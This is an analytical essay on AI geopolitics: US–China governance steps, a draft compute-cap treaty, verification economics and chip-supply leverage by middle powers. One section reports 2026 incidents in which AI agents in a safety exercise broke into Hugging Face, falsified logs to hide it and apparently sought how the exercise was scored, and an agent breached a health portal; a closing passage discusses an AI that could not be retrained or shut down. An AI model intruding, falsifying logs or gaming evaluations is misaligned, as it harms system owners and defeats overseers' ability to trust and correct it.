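Planners must not assign a branch a higher probability because its description is vivid. They should write down an estimate for the bare event before they read or write a detailed account of it. Afterwards they should change the estimate only for a fact that would have changed it if stated in one line, such as that a supplier has already cut off another country. A gripping description of the day the hospitals lose their systems should not change the estimate, though it may well show the minister that *D* is larger than expected, or suggest a signpost.

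Planners can also check that their probabilities add up. If a branch could start in three mutually exclusive ways, the probabilities of those three must sum to the probability of the branch. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped lead, some volunteers received scenario training that included this rule. Collins says in *Better forecasting* that the project's training took less than an hour a year, and counts it as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Other volunteers learned probabilistic reasoning instead, so this rule doesn't account for all of the improvement.

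The check does not apply to branches that can happen together. China could blockade Taiwan while the United States is divided over AI, so the probabilities of those two branches can add up to more than 100%. Each branch's probability only has to add up to 100% with the probability that the branch does not happen.

### The score sheet and the three planners

Each branch that follows gets the same four entries.

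| Entry | What it contains | How a planner uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A range up to the end of 2030 with its source, or "no forecast found" | Compare the whole range with the threshold |
| Decisions changed | What a particular planner would do differently | If there is nothing, *D* is zero and the planner can stop |
| Cost of the hedge | Money, time and lost opportunities if the branch doesn't occur | This is *C*, though one hedge may serve several branches |
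| Signposts | Observable events, each with its warning time | Compare the warning with the time the hedge takes to build |

Forecasts have different end dates and need converting to a common one. For example, a steady 3% chance per year amounts to about 12% between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The ranges should be wide. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster with longer time horizons on topics where experts had no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts, and several of these branches are probably such topics. "No forecast found" means nobody has published a number, and a planner shouldn't read it as zero.

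Forecasters can also assign probabilities to signposts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes researchers who combine scenarios with numerical forecasts of possible events, so that governments can decide what to prepare for first. Forecasters can more easily estimate the chance of a particular export rule by next June than the chance of a new world order, and they will learn sooner whether they were right.

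*D* has no row of its own because, for most branches, any dollar figure would be invented. Planners can instead use the formula to work out how large *D* would need to be. Preparing is worthwhile if *D* is greater than *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*. At a probability of 20%, the preparation has to save more than four times its cost. At 5% the multiple rises to 19, and at 1% to 99. People who know the hedge well can often judge whether a saving of that size is realistic, even if they can't put a figure on the loss.

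The answers depend on who is asking, so the sheet covers three planners:

- A middle-power government can change which suppliers it depends on, what it sells them and which other countries it works with.
- A frontier AI company decides what to build, release or hold back. It depends on chips, electricity and customers in countries whose governments may turn against it.
- An official in Washington or Beijing can restrict exports, fund a national project or negotiate with the other side. Where the two capitals would act differently, the entry covers both.

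The official has to consider how a rival government will interpret a hedge, which the other two mostly don't. The rival may mistake it for preparation to attack. Moving data centres underground to protect them from a strike, for example, could convince the rival that a confrontation is coming. The hedge would then make the future it was meant to guard against more likely, and the official has to weigh that risk when deciding whether to hedge.

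## The United States and China govern advanced AI together

Under joint governance, the United States and China would agree on rules for advanced AI and enforce them together. They could work toward this in five steps, each requiring them to reveal or give up more than the last.

| Step | What each government does | What the other must be able to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
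| Incident warnings | Alerts the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm | Very little, though it has to believe the message | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| Shared test methods | Exchanges ways of testing models for dangerous abilities | Whether the tests work | On the American agenda for November |
| Declared compute | Lists its large data centres and the chips in them | Whether the list is complete | No public sign |
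| Training caps | Forbids training runs above a set size | Whether anyone is training in secret | No public sign |
| Caps on third countries | Stops everyone else from exceeding the limit | What happens in every country with enough chips | No public sign |

Incident warnings and shared tests are cooperation rather than governance, because they don't limit what either country may build.

### Three summits

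Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the first two meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. The clearest result of the May meeting was a Board of Trade, and the specific AI measures appear to date from September.

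That month, officials held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two presidents then agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. They differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

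In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said their interests would not always coincide.

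Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times (2026) reported. The rule targets Chinese organisations that rent computing capacity in overseas data centres instead of buying chips they cannot legally import. To enforce it, American officials need to know who is using which chips abroad. A joint compute declaration would need much the same information, but the US is collecting it to hold China back.

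In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more operations than that, but nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation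 as a whole. Because it governs how armies use AI, it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. The Shenzhen summit probably wasn't a substitute, because five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the dialogue as due in November. Planners shouldn't count it as held until one of the governments describes it.

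### How an incident warning would work

Two incidents in 2026 showed why the governments might want a channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA reported both incidents. No person had ordered the Hugging Face attack, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have carried it out mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

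Suppose the next group of AI agents gets into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese investigators would see falsified logs and an intrusion from American servers, and would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. An early warning from Washington would give them another explanation before they decided how to respond.

Before that warning can arrive, the company must notice the intrusion and tell its own government, an official must judge it serious enough to pass on, and someone in Beijing must be on duty to receive and understand the message. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

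Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the threshold for an alert to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of any incident that touched nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In mid-November the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

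The hardest part may be getting the other government to believe the message. A government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident, so the message alone proves little. To make it convincing, the sender would have to hand over logs or technical details, which might expose its company's methods or its own surveillance. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis depends on how well it protects such information.

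Sharing test methods raises a milder version of this problem. Two governments can keep their results private while sharing a procedure for testing whether a model can hack into a power station. But a good test still shows which abilities its designers worry about, and a developer could use it as a training target.

### A draft treaty for the upper steps

The most detailed plan for declarations, caps and enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

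The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are legal, but developers must report them and accept oversight.

To enforce the ban, the coalition would track existing chips and watch the factories that make new ones. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use. The threshold is this low because of the cap on training. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would then take about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, too slow to be much use to anyone evading the ban. About 160, which fit in twenty ordinary servers, could do it in six months.

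A looser cap would be much easier to check. In the European scenario *Diplomacy*, the two presidents limit open-weight models to 10²⁷ operations. A six-month run of that size needs about 160,000 H100s and over 200 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could probably find such a site using satellite images and power companies' records, but they would have little chance of finding twenty servers in an office basement that way. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a cap low enough to satisfy people who fear superintelligence and one that inspectors can verify without entering ordinary buildings.

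The treaty also prohibits some research, because better algorithms would let a developer do more with the operations it is allowed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. Banning research should slow this progress, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what a researcher is working on. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews to detect prohibited research.

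A technical body would carry out inspections under an executive council of member governments. If members suspected a secret site, they could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to an undeclared location. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, members would start with measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, the draft permits "protective actions", which could include sabotage or military force.

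Scher and his co-authors think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that the political will does not yet exist.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Neither government will keep to a cap if breaking it looks profitable. Let *G* be what a government gains by training above the cap in secret and getting away with it. Let *L* be what it loses if the other side catches it, and *q* the chance that the other side does so before the gain is secure. The expected value of cheating is:

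(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which rearranges to:

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret model would be worth $100 billion to a government that cheats, and that getting caught would cost it $300 billion in lost trade and chips. To deter cheating, the chance of detection then has to exceed 100/400, or 25%. If inspectors have a 40% chance of detecting the model, the expected value of cheating is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −$60 billion, and a government that believes these figures will comply.

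Now suppose its leaders think the first superintelligence would decide the contest, so they value the secret model at $900 billion. The required chance of detection rises to 75%. With the same inspectors, cheating is worth $420 billion.

Inspectors are also less likely to catch a project that finishes quickly. If they have a 5% chance of finding a hidden project in any month, they have about a 26% chance over six months and 71% over two years. The 26% chance would be just enough to deter the six-month project if the prize were $100 billion, but even the 71% chance wouldn't deter the two-year project if the prize were $900 billion. Better algorithms make cheating harder to deter because they shorten the time a project must stay hidden.

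The penalty has to add to whatever the cheat already suffers. Washington could threaten to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, but it already withholds the best ones, and the November rule closed off some of the rented capacity. It could raise *L* by selling China better chips on condition that China complied, which would give it something to take away. That offer may be losing its appeal. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent has described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies build their own.

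The condition must hold for both countries, and each must believe it holds for the other. If American officials expect China to cheat, they risk defeat by complying, which raises their own *G*.

### Where the arrangement would break

Verification would be difficult from the moment China first declared its smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China has such a wide range that inspectors could not tell whether a declaration of 300,000 was honest or concealed more than a million. China would also be admitting that it holds chips American law forbids it to have, and it might expose the people who supplied them. An amnesty for declared chips would partly solve this problem, but American companies that had obeyed the rules would resent it, and Congress might well object.

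Both governments also fear losing ground. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on the day he announced the guardrails, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), and Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". A cap should help the leader keep its advantage, but the follower can still catch up by copying until it reaches the limit. China would have to accept second place at least until then. The argument for a cap is strongest if both sides come to see the next generation of models as a greater danger than the other country, which is most likely to happen after a disaster that hurts them both. The incidents of 2026 led only to a hotline.

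Much of the progress so far depends on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, there would never be a problem. On most plausible timetables, the cap would not have been in force for long when Trump's term ends in January 2029. The understanding is known only from a television interview, so his successor would inherit no published agreement. Trump's cabinet is also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent, who runs the dialogue, is more hawkish.

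The dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes a new quarrel in early December over Chinese regulations and rare earth supplies, less than two weeks before the presidents were due to meet again in Miami. A dispute about minerals could easily stop the AI talks. The militaries have separate contacts, including a crisis communication meeting on 2 and 3 November, so some communication would continue.

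Even if both countries complied perfectly, their agreement would not cover a lot of AI, because the rest of the world has more AI compute than China. Under a strict cap, researchers who wanted to train larger models would have a reason to move, and cloud customers could rent chips in a third country. Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban would slow the movement of capital, but researchers could still take their ideas abroad.

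### The case for expecting little more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help each side understand the risks.

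Other American specialists also expected little. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November, though she thought a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was simply to start a conversation about risk.

The Cold War offers some support for both views. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. A hotline can therefore lead to caps, but that took nine years, and each side could count the other's missile silos from space. On the same schedule, the United States and China would agree a cap in 2035. AI may give them a stronger reason to hurry, but a cap on it may also be harder to check because there is less to count.

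McGuire's argument is persuasive about caps and compute declarations, where a government gives up something its rival could exploit. It applies less to shared testing, which Bessent proposed and which requires governments to give up little. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose similar duties on its own companies without foreign inspectors, and the two could compare how well the duties worked.

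China's larger proposals are multilateral. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, open to many countries and probably based in Shanghai. China and the Netherlands have since issued a joint statement backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. These proposals allow Beijing to present itself as the defender of countries that Washington ignores, and a private arrangement with Washington to govern AI would undercut that image. But Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a bilateral deal may be the only kind he would sign.

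### Countries without a vote

The early steps would benefit most of the world. If the two powers warn each other about runaway agents, an accidental war becomes less likely, and no other country has to do anything. But Australia might reasonably ask why it isn't warned too, since one of the agents got into its health data.

Under a training cap, a French or South Korean company would have to stop at a limit that its government had no part in setting, and inspectors would enter its data centres. If the cap were as low as MIRI's, the company would also lose the right to build models like those that American and Chinese companies had already built and might still be selling. The agreement would then protect those existing products from competition, even if that was not its purpose.

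The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the others gave up the right to acquire them. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. A two-power AI agreement would probably need to offer other countries something similar, such as guaranteed access to the best permitted models. Those countries would want firmer terms, because the five nuclear states still have their weapons half a century later.

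Countries excluded from joint US–China governance may be able to win a say in it, because neither power can track chips at the factory without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch foreign minister has already rejected a proposed American law on chipmaking exports, saying that such controls are for the Netherlands to decide. Commenting on the Dutch statement, John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said Europeans don't want to be left out of talks on governing AI even though they trail in building it.

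### Score sheet for joint governance

This section covers a binding compute declaration or training cap that both governments put into force by the end of 2030. It excludes incident warnings because the two sides have already agreed to them.

A planner without a forecast can work backwards from the cost of preparing to the savings that would justify it. Suppose a middle-power government spends $40 million over four years on a register of its large data centres. If the chance of joint governance is 5%, the register would have to save the government $800 million under an agreement, or 20 times its cost, to break even. That is plausible for a country with tens of billions of dollars in data centres, if good records helped it to negotiate a higher limit or avoid a shutdown during inspections. The register would also help with power planning and export controls, so less of the money would be wasted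 if no agreement came.

The company's position is harder. It can cheaply record how much compute each training run uses, but it has no cheap way to protect itself against a strict cap that would leave its data centres half idle. For officials, research on verification is inexpensive and keeps the option of a deal open. Chip tracking is riskier because Beijing may see it as preparation for another embargo. The warning times below are rough judgements.

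| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Register large data centres; ask for a seat on any inspecting body before the rules are final | Keep training records an outsider can check; plan products that don't need ever-larger models | Staff the incident channel; fund verification research. Washington prepares an amnesty for smuggled chips, and Beijing a count of them |
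| Cost of the hedge | Low: a small office and some paperwork for owners | Low for records; high if it delays data centres | Low for staff and research; chip tracking may alarm the other side |
| Signposts | An invitation to send observers or inspectors: about a year | Laws in both countries requiring incident reports: one to three years | A published alert threshold: two years or more. Joint tests of a model: one to two years. An offer to exchange chip counts: about a year |

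## Suppliers of chipmaking tools and memory set conditions

A country that supplies something every AI chip needs can attach conditions to the sale. It could ask for guaranteed access to the best models, a seat among the inspectors who enforce a training cap, or a promise not to train models above a certain size. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all sell such products. None appears to have used this leverage yet to win terms on AI for itself, though the Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports to China under American pressure.

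### Why memory bites before machines

A supplier's refusal to sell hurts a buyer sooner if the buyer needs the product to keep producing than if it needs the product only to expand. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 lithography machines and planned to add 20 a year. If its supplier stops selling, it still has the 100, but its capacity is 17% below plan after one year and 38% below after three. If it had stockpiled 60 machines, it would stay on plan for three years.

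Every AI chip contains new memory, so a company that runs out can't finish any more chips, however many factories it has. Losing servicing for its chipmaking machines reduces output more gradually, because the machines still work but stop more often and make more faulty chips.

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so they use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones and expose each wafer several times. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of usable chips) at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. A shortage of spare parts would probably cause trouble sooner. According to ASML's *Customer support*, the company fulfils more than 99% of parts requests within 24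 hours, so few customers need large stocks of their own.

Production time further delays the effect of some shortages. A chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages to make, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*, so a chemical missing at the start may not reduce deliveries for months. Memory is joined to the processor near the end, so a memory shortage reduces deliveries as soon as stocks run out.

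These refusals slow the growth of compute but do not switch off data centres that are already running, so a government cannot use the supply chain to stop a particular training run next month.

### What each supplier can withhold

ASML sells parts, software updates and maintenance as well as machines. Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Its machines would take years to replace. UBS analysts expect China to make DUV machines in volume in two to five years, but expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within ten, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. China already has an EUV prototype, reported in December 2025, but ORF America's *Beyond ASML* notes that it isn't commercially viable.

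A complete break with China would put about €9 billion, or a fifth, of ASML's 2026 sales at risk. The investor article *ASML Aktie* adds that demand should exceed the company's planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it could probably sell some of those machines elsewhere. The Dutch government would find it harder to put pressure on the United States than on China. ASML's mirrors come from Germany and its light sources from California. Factories in Taiwan make most American AI chips, so a Dutch embargo aimed at Nvidia would hit TSMC first.

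Japan can withhold light-sensitive coatings, wafers and some tools. The coatings degrade in storage, so buyers can't easily stockpile years of them, and a refusal could stop production within months. But customers respond by finding other suppliers. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Bennett School, 2026). Japanese toolmakers also have a lot to lose. Tokyo Electron gets a bigger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and American firms sell substitutes for many of its products.

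South Korea probably has the most usable chokepoint. Its two memory companies could halt much of the world's AI chip production once buyers' stocks ran out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall much further behind Nvidia if it can't get foreign memory. The American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, but it would need years to build enough factories to replace the Korean supply. If South Korea cut off supply, it would lose sales of one of its largest exports, and Beijing could penalise both companies' factories in China.

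Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, but it is the least free to threaten this because it relies on American help against China. If TSMC stopped deliveries, most of the supply of new AI chips would disappear within months, and other companies would need years to replace it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield" because it gives the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security. Withholding chips from American companies would weaken that interest.

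### What a threat is worth

A supplier's leverage is the damage it can do before the buyer finds a substitute, less what the threat would cost the supplier. Let *d* be the damage to the buyer per month, *s* the months before the damage starts, and *T* the months until a substitute is available. *H* is the supplier's own loss and *R* the cost of retaliation. Then:

leverage = *d*(*T* − *s*) − *H* − *R*

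Suppose the Netherlands wants something from China and could either refuse to sell it new DUV machines or stop servicing the ones it already has. In the table, a Chinese substitute arrives after four years, each month of damage costs China $2 billion, and Beijing's retaliation costs the Netherlands $10 billion. The two dollar figures are invented, while four years is within UBS's range. The Dutch losses are based on IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which puts ASML's Chinese service revenue at $1–1.5 billion and its total sales at risk there at up to $9 billion. Both are treated here as yearly amounts.

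| | Refuse new machines | Stop servicing |
|---|---|---|
| Months before damage starts | 36 | 15 |
| Months of damage before a substitute | 12 | 33 |
| Damage to China | $24 billion | $66 billion |
| Lost Dutch sales over four years | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Retaliation | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Leverage | −$16 billion | $51 billion |

Refusing to sell the machines is a weaker threat than refusing to service them, even though sales bring in far more money. If the substitute arrived within three years, China's stockpile would last until then and the refusal to sell would do no damage. The servicing figure is optimistic, because Chinese companies might stop buying machines that nobody would maintain. The Netherlands would then lose $36 billion, and its leverage would fall to $20 billion.

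Carrying out a threat also shortens *T*. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese company would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart to learn from it. Suppliers therefore do best if the buyer gives way before they cut anything off.

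Positive leverage doesn't guarantee that the buyer will give way. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the contest with its rival may readily accept $66 billion in damage.

### Export controls under American pressure

In most precedents, suppliers have used chokepoints on someone else's behalf. In 2019 a Chinese customer was about to receive an EUV machine from ASML. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. Dutch officials saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine, according to the opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*.

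The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a broader arrangement in 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and the three governments kept the terms quiet, probably to reduce the chance of Chinese retaliation. That year the Dutch extended their controls to the best DUV machines. Chinese companies were already buying by then, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. When governments introduce controls in stages, buyers have time to stockpile equipment, which later makes the controls ineffective.

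American officials then turned to maintenance. In March 2024 the US export controls chief said Washington was asking allies to stop servicing key components in China (TrendForce, *US Reportedly Targets Key Chip Manufacturing Equipment*, 2024). The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further. The Senate version would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension, before Washington applies its own rules to their companies. The Dutch foreign minister has said his government is focused on stopping the bill (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

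Dutch lobbying hasn't stopped the bill so far. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as a concession, toolmakers could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Washington would then control servicing, the fastest-acting part of ASML's leverage. China has issued decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML may break one country's rules by obeying the other's.

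The Dutch have occasionally gained something by cooperating. After updating its export controls in 2024, the Dutch government regained the authority to license two DUV models from the American government, but it had to adopt American policy first.

### How a coalition comes apart

Countries that supply the chip industry need to act together only where their products compete. South Korea could stop production alone by withholding memory, even if the Netherlands kept selling machines, because a factory can't use one in place of the other. Oil producers need to cooperate because a buyer can replace one country's oil with another's, and some chipmaking tools can be replaced in the same way. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers outside the United States had sold billions of dollars of equipment a year to restricted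 Chinese entities that American toolmakers could not supply.

Suppliers of different products would form a coalition mainly to share the punishment. Suppose four countries demand access to frontier models, and the deal would be worth $25 billion to each. The United States responds with $60 billion of tariffs, divided equally among the countries still making the demand. With four members, each pays $15 billion and gains $10 billion overall. Washington can offer one of them slightly more than $10 billion to leave. The other three now pay $20 billion each and gain only $5 billion, so a second country will leave for a little over $5 billion. The last two face tariffs of $30 billion each, more than the deal is worth, and give up without being paid. Washington has spent just over $15 billion to break up a coalition that stood to gain $100 billion before tariffs.

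Washington could offer tariff relief, weapons or early access to an AI model. It can also threaten to withhold intelligence from countries that depend on it for their defence. By April 2026, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group. Beijing has long punished countries one at a time. Pottinger, in *Silicon Triangle*, lists Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and South Korea among those whose trade China has restricted, and quotes Xi Jinping's 2020 instruction to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China".

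Coalition members could make leaving more expensive. If each country in the example deposited $20 billion that it would forfeit by defecting, the first bribe would have to exceed $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Members could also threaten to withhold their products from a defector, but a Dutch refusal to service South Korean factories would hurt ASML too, so Seoul might not believe the threat.

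Side payments may be more realistic, with members that face little retaliation compensating those that face a lot, for instance by buying goods that China had stopped importing. The four countries' combined gains of $40 billion are enough to keep one badly exposed member from leaving. They would need to agree on the payments beforehand, since a country under pressure may not be able to wait while the others negotiate.

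### Backing one superpower

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives a bleak account of what middle powers can achieve. Like *AI 2027*, it assumes that the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI automates AI research. Without an international agreement, it expects the race to end with one superpower dominating the world, a trailing superpower starting a war to stop the leader, or humans losing control of AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could delay the race, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a "handful of years".

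Many middle powers would then resort to what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. The wager succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and respects its junior partner's sovereignty afterwards. If it has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and each later condition has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the wager succeeds about 26% of the time. These odds are invented, but they show how quickly the chance of success falls when several conditions must all hold.

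That alone doesn't show that the wager is a mistake. A neutral Netherlands would face the same risks of war and loss of control unless neutrality let it reduce them. A country that commits itself mainly loses its power to bargain over how the winner treats it. It can keep some of that power by setting terms before it joins. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to obtain American data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House still regards alignment as a bet on the superpower's continued goodwill.

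UBS's estimate raises doubts about the "handful of years". If it takes China a decade to match ASML's best machines, Dutch leverage over China could last into the late 2030s. The United States could probably move faster because it already makes parts of those machines. Advanced AI might speed up the engineering in both countries, so Dutch leverage could disappear sooner than past experience suggests.

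### A treaty among middle powers

The same group followed its model with a proposed treaty to stop anyone, including countries that don't sign, from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft agreement. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, and finally with full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

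The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. As it grew, countries outside it would be at a greater disadvantage. The plan's most original claim is that the superpowers' rivalry could eventually give each of them a reason to join, because either one could then turn the coalition's sanctions on the other.

The EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Canada and Australia easily pass the economic test, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to meet the population requirement. The treaty could also take effect without South Korea or Taiwan and so have little control over chips. A threshold based on output of memory, lithography machines and processors would measure leverage better.

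Timing is a bigger problem, because superpowers may accept enormous economic losses once they think superintelligence is close. The proposal includes force for this reason, but its members would struggle to credibly threaten a nuclear-armed superpower, and the group's earlier paper called nuclear threats over AI "exceedingly shaky". In later discussion, the group conceded that the first version had not dealt with Washington or Beijing getting members to defect one by one, and suggested very heavy penalties for defection. The treaty makes most sense as an early agreement among countries that already fear superintelligence enough to accept real losses, but there is little sign of such agreement in 2026.

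### Trading help for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers help the United States in return for continued access to frontier AI. Middle powers could build secure data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI still needs factories, workers and local knowledge to produce most things, and many of these are outside the United States.

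For the bargain to work, middle powers need a credible alternative to it. Forethought suggests that they should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington refuses them access. Selling to China would hurt the United States more than an ordinary refusal to sell, because it would also strengthen a US rival. But middle powers would have to reverse years of export controls, provoke the country that defends most of them, and give China equipment they couldn't take back. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside current political debate. Even a government that only hinted at such sales would risk Washington ignoring the hint or retaliating.

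As a fallback, Forethought proposes building superintelligence to refuse to help the United States overpower other countries. This would bind Washington only if no later government could retrain the system or switch it off, so Americans would have to give an AI permanent control over part of their military power. Forethought recognises how unlikely they are to agree. Less drastic demands, such as publishing the instructions that govern military AI, would be easier to win, but a later government could also abandon them more easily.

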